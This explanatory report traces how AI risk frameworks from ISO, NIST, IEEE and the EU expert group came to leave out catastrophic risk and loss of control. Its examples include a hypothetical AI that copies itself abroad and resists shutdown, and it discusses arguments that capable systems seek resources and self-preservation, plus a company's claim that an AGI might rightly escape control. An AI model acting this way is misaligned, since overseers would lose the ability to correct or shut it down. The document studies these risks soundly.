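# How enterprise AI risk frameworks came to leave out catastrophic risk

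## What risk frameworks do and how they can leave a risk out

An enterprise risk framework sets out how an organisation should identify, assess, treat and monitor the risks it faces or creates. AI risk frameworks apply that process to AI systems, such as a model that scores loan applicants at a bank or one that sorts X-rays in a hospital. Standards bodies, governments and expert groups wrote the main ones between 2019 and 2023. These frameworks cover issues such as bias, privacy, security and unreliable outputs at length. Most contain little or nothing on AI systems escaping human control, or on harm to a whole society. A few do mention such dangers, but how far they cover them depends largely on the exact wording.

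### Who writes the frameworks, and how far they bind

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies. Its technical committees draft a text and the national members vote on it. An ISO guide needs at least 75% of the votes cast, so just over a quarter can block it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, holds no such vote. According to its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), NIST wrote the framework because Congress told it to, and took public comments while drafting it.

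The readers of risk frameworks are mostly people inside organisations. The 2009 edition of ISO 31000, ISO's general standard on managing risk, listed its readers as those who set risk policy, those accountable for it, those who check how well it works, and those who write other standards (reprinted in ISO 2018, a marked-up comparison with the 2018 edition). Through that last group, ISO 31000's definitions reach other standards. NIST, for example, adapted part of its own account of risk from ISO 31000.

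ISO 31000 and NIST's AI framework are both voluntary. An organisation may follow only part of ISO 31000, and ISO states that organisations cannot use it for certification.

A certifiable standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, contains requirements. Davies writes in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* that any organisation that wants the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has to implement the standard's clauses. An independent body checks that it has, and ISO, which published the standard jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), issues no certificates itself (ISO, *conformity assessment*). ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, which means it covers an organisation's policies, roles and processes, not the safety of a particular product. ISO (2023) presents it as a way to manage AI risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific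 AI applications", so a company can hold the certificate and still run a dangerous model.

A law binds everyone within its scope. California's Senate Bill 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many different tasks and go into many products. The largest of these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Violations carry civil penalties. Large developers must also describe how they incorporate national and international standards, which are voluntary. If those standards contain no method for catastrophic risk, the developers have to find one elsewhere.

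### The process, step by step

Most frameworks follow the same steps, usually in the order given by ISO 31000. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds much the same stages in other risk standards. In a hypothetical example, a regional electricity company wants an AI system to forecast demand and switch parts of the grid on and off.

1. Set scope and criteria. The company decides which systems and activities the exercise covers and how much risk it will accept. The amount of risk an organisation or society is prepared to accept is its risk tolerance. This company might look only at the control-room software and tolerate one long outage a year.
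2. Identify. Staff write down what could go wrong, from what source and with what result, usually in a list called a risk register. Theirs has bad forecasts, corrupted data and an intruder on the network.
3. Analyse. They estimate how likely each event is and how bad it would be.
4. Evaluate. They compare the estimates with the criteria from the first step and decide which risks are acceptable.
5. Treat. For the rest they might add a manual override, keep the AI away from certain switches, or buy insurance.
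6. Monitor. They watch whether the measures work, keep records, and go round again when something changes.

The criteria in the first step can be very exact. Ziosi and colleagues cite US aviation, where failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. Developers of frontier AI mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards. These thresholds are a proxy for risk and don't specify the probability or size of the harm.

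Insurance, in the fifth step, protects the company's finances but doesn't help a town without power. ISO 31000 still counts passing a risk on, or simply accepting it, as treatment. Ziosi and colleagues prefer the word "mitigation" because they want to discuss only measures that make harm less likely or less severe.

Each step builds on the one before, so a risk left out early stays out. If the scope excludes it, nobody records or analyses it. The scope often rests on the system's intended purpose, the use for which its provider designs and markets it. This works tolerably for a system that sorts X-rays, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose to start from. Ziosi and colleagues argue that the people managing its risks have to look beyond intended uses. They also note that existing AI risk standards mainly address narrow AI, built for one kind of task, and that most of the work on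 them predates general-purpose systems. The omission of catastrophic risk may have arisen partly this way, without anyone intending it.

### Three definitions of risk

The current edition of ISO 31000 defines risk by its effect on objectives. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its AI framework, defines it as a combination of an event's probability and its consequences. ISO/IEC Guide 51 (2014), which advises drafters of safety standards, bases its definition on harm.

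| Text | What risk is | Whose losses count | Who sets the acceptable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | "effect of uncertainty on objectives" | Anyone's, if they bear on the objectives chosen | The organisation |
| NIST AI framework | An event's probability combined with the magnitude of its consequences | Individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment, the planet | The organisation, subject to law and sector rules |
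| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | The probability of harm combined with its severity | People who suffer injury or ill health; owners of damaged property; the environment | Society, through its "current values" |

Suppose the electricity company's new system could fail and black out the region for three weeks, killing patients and stopping water pumps. Under Guide 51, each death is harm whether or not it affects the company, and NIST's list includes harm to the whole region. Under ISO 31000, the deaths count only if they affect one of the company's objectives. They might do so indirectly, by threatening its licence or profits, or directly, if the company has made public safety an objective.

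So ISO's definition of risk does not exclude catastrophe. Its notes allow objectives of any kind and at any level, and ISO's definition of a stakeholder includes people affected by a decision. But the standard covers "risk faced by organizations", and it is not obvious that an organisation faces the risks it creates for others.

People who combine probability with severity often multiply them. A one-in-10,000 chance per year of a million deaths then comes to 100 expected deaths a year, fifty times the toll of an accident that kills two people every year. A company worth $50 million that could cause this disaster might count only its own financial losses. It cannot lose more than $50 million, so it would record the disaster in its risk register as an expected loss of $5,000 a year.

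Guide 51 is narrow too, although it may look like the best of the three to anyone worried about large-scale harm. It covers products and systems in their intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning misuse that follows from readily predictable human behaviour. It also explains "safe" as protected from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm". A committee drafting a standard may judge that a new kind of danger, one that experts still argue about, is neither recognised nor likely.

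NIST's list of who can suffer harm is the widest, but the same chapter advises organisations to fold AI risk into their broader enterprise risk management, where risk may be measured differently. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft written for NIST and open for comment until December 7, 2026, places technology risk in the context of an enterprise's mission and business objectives. In its announcement, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), NIST even lists "super intelligence" alongside privacy and supply chains among the disciplines that such risk management spans, and promises a way to express risks "in financial, mission, and reputational terms". A public agency's mission may well include protecting the public, but a private company's may not.

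### Catastrophic risk and loss of control

Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on the scale of a society or larger, such as mass deaths or the collapse of essential systems. For example, a terrorist group could use an AI model to help make a virus that kills millions.

Lawmakers define catastrophic risk very differently. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, as quoted in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks*, concerns events that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation, and it uses a separate term, existential risk, for outcomes that would mean human extinction. California's Senate Bill 53 sets a far lower threshold. Under it, a risk is catastrophic if a frontier model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of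 the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user. An earlier version of the bill set the number of people at 100, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Neither number is derived from the technology. The word "catastrophic" in a framework is therefore weak evidence of what its writers had in mind.

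Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. For example, a system might copy itself to computers in several countries and keep running after its developer orders a shutdown, while nobody can find all the copies.

Definitions of loss of control vary too, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares several without finding a common one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that wording because it is narrow and keeps attention on catastrophic and existential cases. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing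 the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A model that ignored shutdown commands for an afternoon would arguably meet the European definition but fall well short of the narrower one.

The two concepts overlap but are not the same. The terrorists' virus involves no loss of control, because the model did what its users asked. And a runaway system might do only modest damage before someone stopped it at great expense.

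For most uses of AI, a hospital or a bank seems to have no reason to assess threats to civilisation. A loan-scoring model will not bring down a society, and asking about that on a form would waste time. The electricity company has more reason to ask. Bengio and colleagues describe three features of a deployment that bear on loss of control: how critical the connected systems are (energy grids are among their examples), what resources the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. The company has a say in all three, and the model's developer may not know what it chose.

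### Five ways to leave a risk out

A document can omit a risk in at least five ways. The examples are invented.

1. Stating an exclusion: "This guideline does not cover AI systems that act beyond human control."
2. Staying silent: a sixty-page guide to AI risk has no sentence about harm to anyone but the company and its customers.
3. Narrowing by definition: "'Harm' means financial loss or physical injury to a user of the product."
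4. Deferring to a later edition: "The committee will take up long-term risks in version 2."
5. Leaving the judgement to each organisation: "Users of this framework should decide which severe risks are relevant to them."

Stated exclusions, deferrals and silence call for different kinds of evidence. A stated exclusion appears in the text and can be sensible. Senate Bill 53, for example, excludes harm from information that is already public in much the same form, since a model adds little there. Readers can easily check a deferral once the later edition comes out. Silence is the hardest to interpret because the final text is the same whether nobody raised the risk or somebody did and lost the argument, and only drafts, comments and minutes can show which happened.

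Narrow definitions and delegated judgements are easy to miss because the document may still appear to cover the risk. For example, NIST's chapter, which is voluntary, lists catastrophic risks among the grounds for stopping development and deployment until people can manage the danger. But NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance, and where no established guidelines exist, it leaves organisations to define a "reasonable" one. In those cases, whether work stops depends on the judgement of the organisation that wants to proceed.

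### The documents by date

The 2019 texts are more statements of principle than step-by-step frameworks, but later writers borrowed from them. For example, NIST adapted its description of an AI system partly from the OECD's.

- 2019: *Ethically Aligned Design*, first edition, from the engineers' association IEEE
- 2019: *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, from the European Commission's expert group
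- 2019: the Recommendation on AI of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD)
- 2023: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework 1.0
- 2023: ISO/IEC 23894, guidance on AI risk management, and ISO/IEC 42001
- From 2023: frontier safety policies, in which developers publish which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them
- 2024: the EU AI Act, followed in 2025 by its code of practice for general-purpose models
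- From 2024: NIST's profiles for AI, supplements that apply its framework to one technology, sector or use
- 2025: California's Senate Bill 53

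## IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design and its missing chapter on superintelligence

*Ethically Aligned Design* is a guide to the ethics of AI by volunteers working under the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body with over 400,000 members. IEEE released public drafts in December 2016 and December 2017, and the First Edition in 2019. Both drafts had a chapter on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, but the First Edition has no such chapter. AGI means AI that does at least as well as people across many kinds of task, and superintelligence would far exceed them.

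IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* is a voluntary guide, not a standard. But one stated goal of its first draft (2016) was to provide recommendations for future IEEE standards, so its choice of subjects mattered beyond the guide's own readers.

### What the chapter recommended

IEEE began informal work on the project in late 2015 and launched it publicly in April 2016. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Newman, 2017) says IEEE wanted to get past both fear and "uncritical admiration", and to show that attention to ethics would help innovation "while diminishing fear in the process". Winfield (2016), a roboticist who co-chaired the committee on general principles, recalled "a very demanding timetable", with most meetings by phone and a gathering in The Hague in late August.

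Eight committees each wrote a chapter. In December 2016, the committee on AGI and superintelligence had six members, while the one on embedding values in AI had 25. Malo Bourgon and Richard Mallah led the superintelligence committee. Bourgon was chief operating officer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on making powerful AI systems benefit humanity, and has since become its chief executive, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's profile *Malo Bourgon*. Mallah directed AI projects at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that promotes safe and beneficial AI, and also worked at a data company, Cambridge Semantics. The other members were Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bart Selman of Cornell, Carrick Flynn of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville. Most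 of the six came from the small field that studied the dangers of advanced AI, and the chapter relied heavily on that field's papers, several by committee members.

The committee argued that if a designer gives an AI system a slightly wrong objective, the system may pursue it in ways nobody wanted. For instance, a cleaning robot rewarded whenever its camera shows no dirt could cover the camera. The committee also cited an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro that sufficiently capable systems will by default try to acquire resources and preserve themselves, because both help with almost any goal. It expected such problems to get worse as systems became more capable. The chapter was describing loss of control, though it did not use that term.

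IEEE printed five goals that the committee set for every AI research team:

- contribute to research on known safety problems
- make systems transparent enough for their operators to understand how they reason
- build secure environments for testing systems that may be unsafe
- make sure that systems fail gracefully when they meet strange inputs or suddenly gain new abilities
- make systems "corrigible", so that they let their operators shut them down and modify them, and help if the job is difficult

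The committee thought teams had to do this early. It drew an analogy with the programming language C, whose designers chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the beginning. This saved memory but left programs open to buffer overflows, in which data spills past the space set aside for it, and attackers were still exploiting them decades later. The committee feared that a team might likewise choose a method of building AI and only later discover that its systems were hard to make safe. It wanted systems that were "safe by design", meaning that the extra precautions should prove unnecessary if everything went to plan. A system with strong incentives to manipulate its operators would fail this test even if some restriction stopped it from doing so.

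The chapter also advised organisations working on very capable systems to set up review boards of impartial experts and involve them from the beginning of a project. The organisations should decide in advance which events would trigger a special review, such as a system dramatically outperforming expectations, rapidly improving itself, or failing to be corrigible. Later frontier safety policies rest on a similar idea of agreeing on warning signs beforehand. The committee wanted researchers to share safety work openly, but it was less sure about openness for other research, given the economic and political stakes. It also wanted researchers to be able to report poor practice without fear of retaliation.

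All this was for people who build advanced AI, so a hospital or an electricity company buying a system would have found little in the chapter to act on. The chapter's wording was also milder than its sources might suggest. The committee compared the possible effects of AI with those of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and warned that small defects could have "a very large impact", but never used the words "extinction" or "catastrophe".

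### The second draft and the public's comments

IEEE took comments on the first draft until March 6, 2017. A company called Artificial General Intelligence Inc. posted a hostile response on a blogging site that January, though it is unclear whether the company also sent it to IEEE. The company complained that nobody had shown AGI to be anywhere close, and that IEEE was spreading fear and might burden basic research with rules meant for products. It argued that driverless cars put lives at risk and need ethical rules, but that academic research on AGI does not.

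The committee's point about C is a kind of reply, because if early design choices determine how safe a system can be, rules that apply only to finished products come too late. The company objected to the remedy and the timing but did not really deny the danger. It went on to argue that an AGI smarter than people might resent its restrictions and escape human control, and that people should therefore grant it rights.

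The second draft kept the chapter. IEEE then published the public's responses as received in *EADv2 Feedback*. The roughly 70 responses included ones from Intel, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the AI company GoodAI and 16 groups of engineering students at the University of Virginia. Karen Rivoire, who had worked in marketing and human resources, wanted an end to "the imagery of men and robots taking over", arguing that sustainability campaigns had shown that fear-mongering does not work. Ross Nippoldt, a software tester, thought self-regulation had failed in banking, tobacco and other industries, and asked IEEE to recommend a way to create unbiased outside checks.

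Emil Vlad, an engineer, commented on the draft page by page. In response to the chapter about design methods, he suggested that makers should keep AI ethically neutral, like a knife, and pass as much of the responsibility as possible to the user. The AGI committee had asked for nearly the reverse in the first draft, where it wanted developers to make good outcomes depend as little as possible on the operators' virtue. Vlad also wanted people to be able to override a system manually wherever possible, which fits the committee's concerns better.

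Some readers disliked talk of AI takeover or thought it premature. Their comments may have led IEEE to drop the chapter, but there is no evidence that they did.

### Timing or a deliberate exclusion

The First Edition is 294 pages long, according to Tech Monitor, which reported that IEEE described it as three years' work involving thousands of experts. Its eleven chapters cover well-being, personal data, law, policy and more. In the introduction, IEEE mentioned "possible negative long-term effects on societal well-being" and risks to critical infrastructure. One of the eight general principles is that creators should guard against "all potential misuses and risks" of systems in operation, which on a generous reading includes loss of control. But a principle this broad doesn't help a developer deal with a system that resists being shut down.

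IEEE disclosed the gap in the acknowledgements, where it thanked three committees whose chapters it could not include "for timing reasons". The chapters covered AGI and superintelligence, autonomous weapons, and extended reality (technologies such as virtual reality). Once they had completed their review and IEEE had accepted them, they could appear in *Ethically Aligned Design* or in other IEEE publications.

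There are good reasons to take this at face value. Even a nervous institution would be unlikely to suppress a subject like extended reality. The same pages list Bourgon and Mallah as chairs of a working committee. A January 2019 conference biography from the Future of Life Institute (2019) also lists Bourgon as co-chair, although it uses an old name for the IEEE project and may have been out of date. Mallah and Monique Morrow, who co-chaired the extended reality group, both sat on the executive committee, so anyone who wanted to suppress the AGI chapter would have had to do so in front of one of its leaders. A group of volunteers, especially a small one, can also easily miss a deadline.

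Some of the facts fit less well. The AGI chapter had been in the guide since the first draft, where it took up only seven pages. The committees on affective computing (systems that detect or simulate emotion) and classical ethics were newer and had no chapter in that draft, yet both had chapters in the First Edition. Two of the three missing chapters dealt with weapons and superintelligence, probably the most contentious subjects in the project. Mallah's seat is also weaker evidence than it looks, because one member of a 17-person executive committee could have objected and lost.

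IEEE also had to accept the chapters. A chapter can be late because its writers are slow or because reviewers keep asking for changes to something they don't like, and "timing reasons" would be true in either case.

A delay seems the more likely explanation for the AGI chapter's absence in 2019, mainly because of the extended reality chapter and because IEEE named the missing work and its leaders in print. It explains the years since less well. It is unclear whether IEEE ever published a finished version of the chapter. If it did not, the delay became an omission, and this may have happened without anyone deciding to leave the chapter out. Meanwhile, other work cited the First Edition. In a later paper for businesses, for example, IEEE told companies that everyone who works with AI has a duty to implement it ethically, and referred them to the First Edition's principle on human rights.

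Raja Chatila, who chaired the executive committee for Ethically Aligned Design, also sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, as did committee members Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi.

### The 7000 series

IEEE's 7000 series is a set of standards on the ethics of technology. The First Edition influenced the series less than one might expect, because much of the work began earlier. By December 2016, IEEE had approved three projects: IEEE 7000 (a process for addressing ethical concerns during system design), IEEE 7001 (transparency of autonomous systems), and IEEE 7002 (data privacy). In its summary of the second draft, IEEE credited both drafts of Ethically Aligned Design, and the people in that project, with inspiring the series.

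The early working groups started while the AGI chapter was still in the guide, so its later absence cannot explain what they chose to cover. Their subjects closely match those of other committees, which dealt with design methods, general principles and personal data. The subjects of later projects included algorithmic bias, well-being and employers' use of data.

None of the standards in the series specifically addresses loss of control. A team that follows IEEE 7000 could raise it as an ethical concern about its own system, but the standard leaves that judgement to the team. Transparency, the subject of IEEE 7001, was also one of the AGI committee's five goals. But the committee wanted developers to understand a system well enough to be confident that it would stay safe even after a rapid jump in its abilities, which is much harder than explaining a decision to a user or an accident investigator.

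The closest match is IEEE 7009, on the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. A fail-safe is a mechanism that brings a system to a safe state when something goes wrong, such as a brake that engages when a robot loses power. Fail-safes would help with many of the accidents that worried the AGI committee. But an ordinary fail-safe works only if the system does not interfere with it, and the committee was also thinking of systems that would have reasons to do so. It therefore advised developers to treat tripwires, monitors and similar restrictions as a backup and to focus mainly on building systems that would not need them.

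## The EU expert group's ethics guidelines of 2019

The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* are a voluntary guide that 52 experts wrote for the European Commission, the European Union's executive, and published on April 8, 2019. The Commission later drew on them for its legislation, including the EU AI Act.

In a public draft of December 2018, the group described how an AI that keeps improving itself might stop following human values. In the final version, it replaced this description with a footnote that mentioned the danger but added that many people consider it unrealistic.

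### Fifty-two experts and a short deadline

The Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018, shortly after publishing a strategy for AI in Europe. It asked the group for ethics guidelines for people who develop or use AI, and for recommendations to governments on policy and investment. The fullest account of the work is Smuha's *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). She coordinated the group for the Commission, so she knew the process well but was not a neutral observer.

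The group had six months to produce a draft and three more to revise it, and it met nine times in person. Its rules called for members to adopt documents by consensus. Anyone could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but nobody did. Smuha argues that the consensus rule kept any one interest group from imposing its views. It probably also gave individual members some power to block, because a group with a fixed deadline can't risk many walkouts.

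In *No red lines*, an article that the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch published in English, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Lobbying associations brought the industry total to 26, half the group. They counted just four members who specialised in ethics and ten who represented consumer or civil rights groups. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, gave similar figures in slides on the European Parliament's website. He listed 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, with "only 4 philosophers" among them. These add up to 52 without a separate entry for lobbying associations, so he must have counted those in another category.

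Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Klöver and Fanta that industry had too much weight. The software company SAP, for example, had one of its AI experts in the group, belonged to a lobbying association that also had a seat, and had the group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, on its supervisory board. According to Smuha, the Commission included companies because they would have to put the guidelines into practice.

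At least one member, Jaan Tallinn, knew a lot about catastrophic risk. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is a major funder of work on existential risk and co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Two people from the centre, Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin, also advised the group. Ignorance therefore can't explain how the group handled the subject.

### The longer-term concerns in the draft

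The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) had a section on "critical concerns raised by AI". It covered identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass for human, citizen scoring (a public authority rating people's general character or conduct), lethal autonomous weapons, and "potential longer-term concerns". The members could not agree on how serious these concerns were, and said so at the top of the section. Only the longer-term concerns had a second notice, in which the members called that part "highly controversial" and asked the public for advice.

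The members argued that all AI at the time was specific to one domain and needed skilled people to set its targets precisely. They considered anything beyond that speculative, and thought the worst scenarios might be very improbable. But some of those scenarios could do very great harm, so a proper risk assessment would keep considering them and society should invest in reducing the uncertainty. In risk management terms, the members wanted to identify these risks and start analysing them, and left treatment for later.

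They gave three examples, with a footnote on each:

- **Artificial consciousness**, meaning AI systems with subjective experience. These systems might suffer in large numbers, and people might have to grant them rights.
- **Artificial moral agents**, which would reach their own moral judgements and act on them. This could make it hard to keep humans responsible for what happens.
- **Self-improving AGI**, in which each generation of AI develops a potentially more powerful one without supervision. Even if the designers had carefully built in human values, nothing would guarantee that those values survived the process.

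Only the footnote on AGI clearly describes a route to loss of control, and in it the group did not explain what such a system might do to people. The passage on consciousness is largely about harm to machines, a particular interest of Metzinger's. His *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter* calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it.

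The draft was also less detailed than IEEE's chapter on superintelligence, which had set out five goals for research teams. The expert group wrote only that AGI research should follow safety conditions and the ethics of risk. Even if the passage had survived intact, developers would have learned from it that experts were worried, but not what to do about it.

### What remained in April 2019

The public had six weeks to comment, and more than 500 people or organisations did. Smuha reports that the respondents contradicted each other on several subjects, most blatantly on whether the guidelines should cover AGI and artificial moral agents. The group's own members were also divided on this question.

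The final version still has a heading on longer-term concerns, with a short paragraph beneath it.

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | In the first chapter, with the ethical principles | In a closing section of examples |
| Dangers named | Artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and self-improving AGI, in the main text | A similar list that includes superintelligence, in a footnote |
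| Explanation of each danger | A footnote on each | None |
| What the group recommended | Keep them in view and invest in reducing the uncertainty | Keep them in view and reassess them regularly |

Klöver and Fanta overstated the change when they wrote that the section had disappeared completely and that only a hint in a footnote remained. The paragraph survived, though most of its substance had gone. People who read only the main text learn that critical long-term concerns may exist, but not what they are. The group also did not say who should do the regular reassessment.

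In the footnote, the group conceded that some people count AGI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and superintelligence among the long-term concerns, but added that many others consider them "unrealistic". Mentioning the subject is better than omitting it, because readers can see that somebody raised it. But contrasting "some" with "many" suggests which view to prefer without giving an argument for it.

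The footnote also shifted the question from whether the dangers deserved study to whether they were realistic. In the draft, the group had granted that the dangers might be very improbable but concluded that they deserved study anyway. A company has a reason to enter a danger in its risk register if it reads that the danger is unlikely but severe, but it will probably leave the danger out if it reads that many experts find it unrealistic.

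Metzinger and the mathematician Olle Häggström tried to save more of the text. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), Häggström recalled that they had worked on passages for the guidelines late in the process, without success. He quoted a newspaper article in which Metzinger complained that the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies had been destroyed.

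### The case against the passage

Klöver and Fanta, who interviewed Metzinger and other members, reported that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi had threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in the document. The article includes no response from Dignum or Floridi and does not make clear who told the reporters about the threat.

Smuha doesn't mention a threat or name anyone, but her account fits the view that the dispute was not simply between industry and its critics. She writes that members argued about AGI and artificial moral agents until the last hour of the last meeting, and that on the most controversial points their opinions often did not split by stakeholder group. Most members accepted that long-term risks should be assessed. They disagreed about whether AGI and moral agents were examples.

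Floridi had already argued in *Should We Be Afraid of AI?*, a 2016 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, that truly intelligent machines are logically possible but utterly implausible. Nobody knows how to begin building one, he wrote, and people barely understand their own intelligence. In his view, today's machines do useful things without understanding anything, and worrying about superintelligence distracts from the problems these machines already cause.

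On this view, the passage could have done damage. The group was writing for practitioners, and a bank or hospital could do nothing about self-improving AGI. The draft also put AGI next to machine consciousness, for which the group itself noted there is no widely accepted theory. A sceptical official who read that page might have taken the rest of the section less seriously, including the parts on face recognition and citizen scoring, which were already in use. And someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can reasonably refuse to sign a warning about it. The guidelines did include a disclaimer that members might not agree with every sentence, but readers often overlook disclaimers.

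The main weakness of this case is that the draft passage was so modest. The group had already accepted that the probability might be very low, so Floridi's argument defeats the passage only if the probability is low enough to ignore. "Nobody knows how to build it" seems a weak basis for such confidence, because it also means that nobody knows how far away it is. The draft also offered the reassurance that all AI was still specific to one domain, but this was out of date within a few years, once companies began selling general-purpose models. That change doesn't prove that AI will escape human control, but it removed one reason for treating the danger as remote.

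In hindsight, it seems the group could have compromised by dropping artificial consciousness, which raises different questions, and keeping the explanation of how a self-improving system might lose its designers' values. It is unclear whether anyone proposed this.

It is also unclear how hard Tallinn fought for the passage. He signed the guidelines, as all the members did. When they came out, CSER's announcement listed the seven main requirements and noted that many in the field had welcomed the document, but did not mention long-term risk. Tallinn and his colleagues may have thought a weak reference better than none, or they may just have preferred not to complain there.

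### The separate dispute over red lines

Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, originally had the job of defining "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should ever do with AI. They held several workshops and drew up a number of prohibitions. The reporters' examples, none of which has much to do with superintelligence, are citizen scoring, automated identification of people by their faces, AI systems that operate in disguise, and research on autonomous weapons.

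According to Metzinger, industry members then pressed the group to delete the term "red lines" from the entire document. Pachl singled out Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of Digitaleurope, a lobbying association whose members include Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. Pachl said Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure that AI was presented favorably and that the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

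The guidelines kept the four subjects but presented them as concerns. At least part of this change came before the public consultation, since the December draft already used the heading "critical concerns", though the members had not agreed even on that milder wording.

Smuha defends the final text on the grounds that it still sets limits. The group wrote that some fundamental rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and that nobody may balance them against other goals. It also wrote that if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, developers should not go ahead with the system in that form. Metzinger acknowledged this in his slides, but still held that the text no longer had any non-negotiable red lines.

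With a red line against citizen scoring, a company would know in advance that it could not build a scoring system. The group's rule on trade-offs instead requires the company to decide whether its own trade-off is acceptable, and the company has an obvious interest in finding that it is. NIST's framework leaves a similar judgement to organisations when it lets them define a "reasonable" risk tolerance.

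Industry also had a much clearer motive to oppose the red lines, because a ban on automated face recognition would have cost some companies business, while a paragraph about keeping AGI in view threatened no product on the market. Some industry members may have been glad to lose both, but the reports connect industry only with the removal of the red lines. Industry was not united on these either, since Bergmann helped to draw them up.

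### Metzinger's charge of "ethics washing"

Metzinger used the affair to popularise a broader accusation of "ethics washing", which he defined in his slides as organising and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. His examples included the guidelines that technology companies write for themselves and a Facebook-funded institute for AI ethics in Munich. In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019), he urged universities to take the debate away from industry.

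In the newspaper article, he described the guidelines as a compromise of which he was "not proud" but also as the best document of its kind in the world, according to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He considered the phrase "trustworthy AI" "conceptual nonsense", because only people can be trustworthy, but he liked the strategy behind it. In an interview with Forschung & Lehre (2021), a German magazine on higher education, he argued that Europe had already lost parts of the technology race to the United States and China, and that AI that people could trust on ethical grounds might become its selling point.

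There is some evidence that the group delayed its work on regulation. Klöver and Fanta reported that it had stopped discussing possible laws in November 2018 for fear of not finishing the guidelines in time. The pause suited Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl shared responsibility for drafting the proposals on regulation, and Pachl said that even the preliminary talks had become heated.

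Smuha replies that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines from the start, so it makes little sense to blame the group for writing them. Several readers of the draft had worried about ethics washing, so a small team of members went through the text to separate legal duties from ethical ones. The group also stated that the guidelines were not a substitute for regulation or meant to deter it.

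The group published its policy recommendations on June 26, 2019, less than three months after the guidelines. It asked the EU to explore binding rules on the "critical concerns" and to consider making traceability, audits and advance oversight mandatory for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

The EU later legislated, so the guidelines did not replace regulation, though they may have delayed it by a few months. Metzinger's complaint about the content is better supported, because the group did weaken the text on both red lines and long-term risk. But "ethics washing" does not explain the treatment of long-term risk well if the most determined opponents were academics who thought the danger was imaginary.

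### The 2020 assessment list for companies

The assessment list, a set of questions that organisations can use to check their own AI systems, is the part of the guidelines most like an enterprise risk framework. The group ran out of time to test the list before publishing it, so it released a trial version with the guidelines and invited organisations to try it between June and December 2019. The group published the finished *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, or ALTAI, in July 2020, when its mandate ended.

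ALTAI turns seven requirements into questions. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists them as:

1. human agency and oversight
2. technical robustness and safety
3. privacy and data governance
4. transparency
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. societal and environmental well-being
7. accountability

The group put long-term risk among the examples in the closing section of the guidelines, not among the seven requirements, so a checklist built from the requirements had no obvious place for it. The sixth requirement mentions future generations, but in connection with sustainability and the environment.

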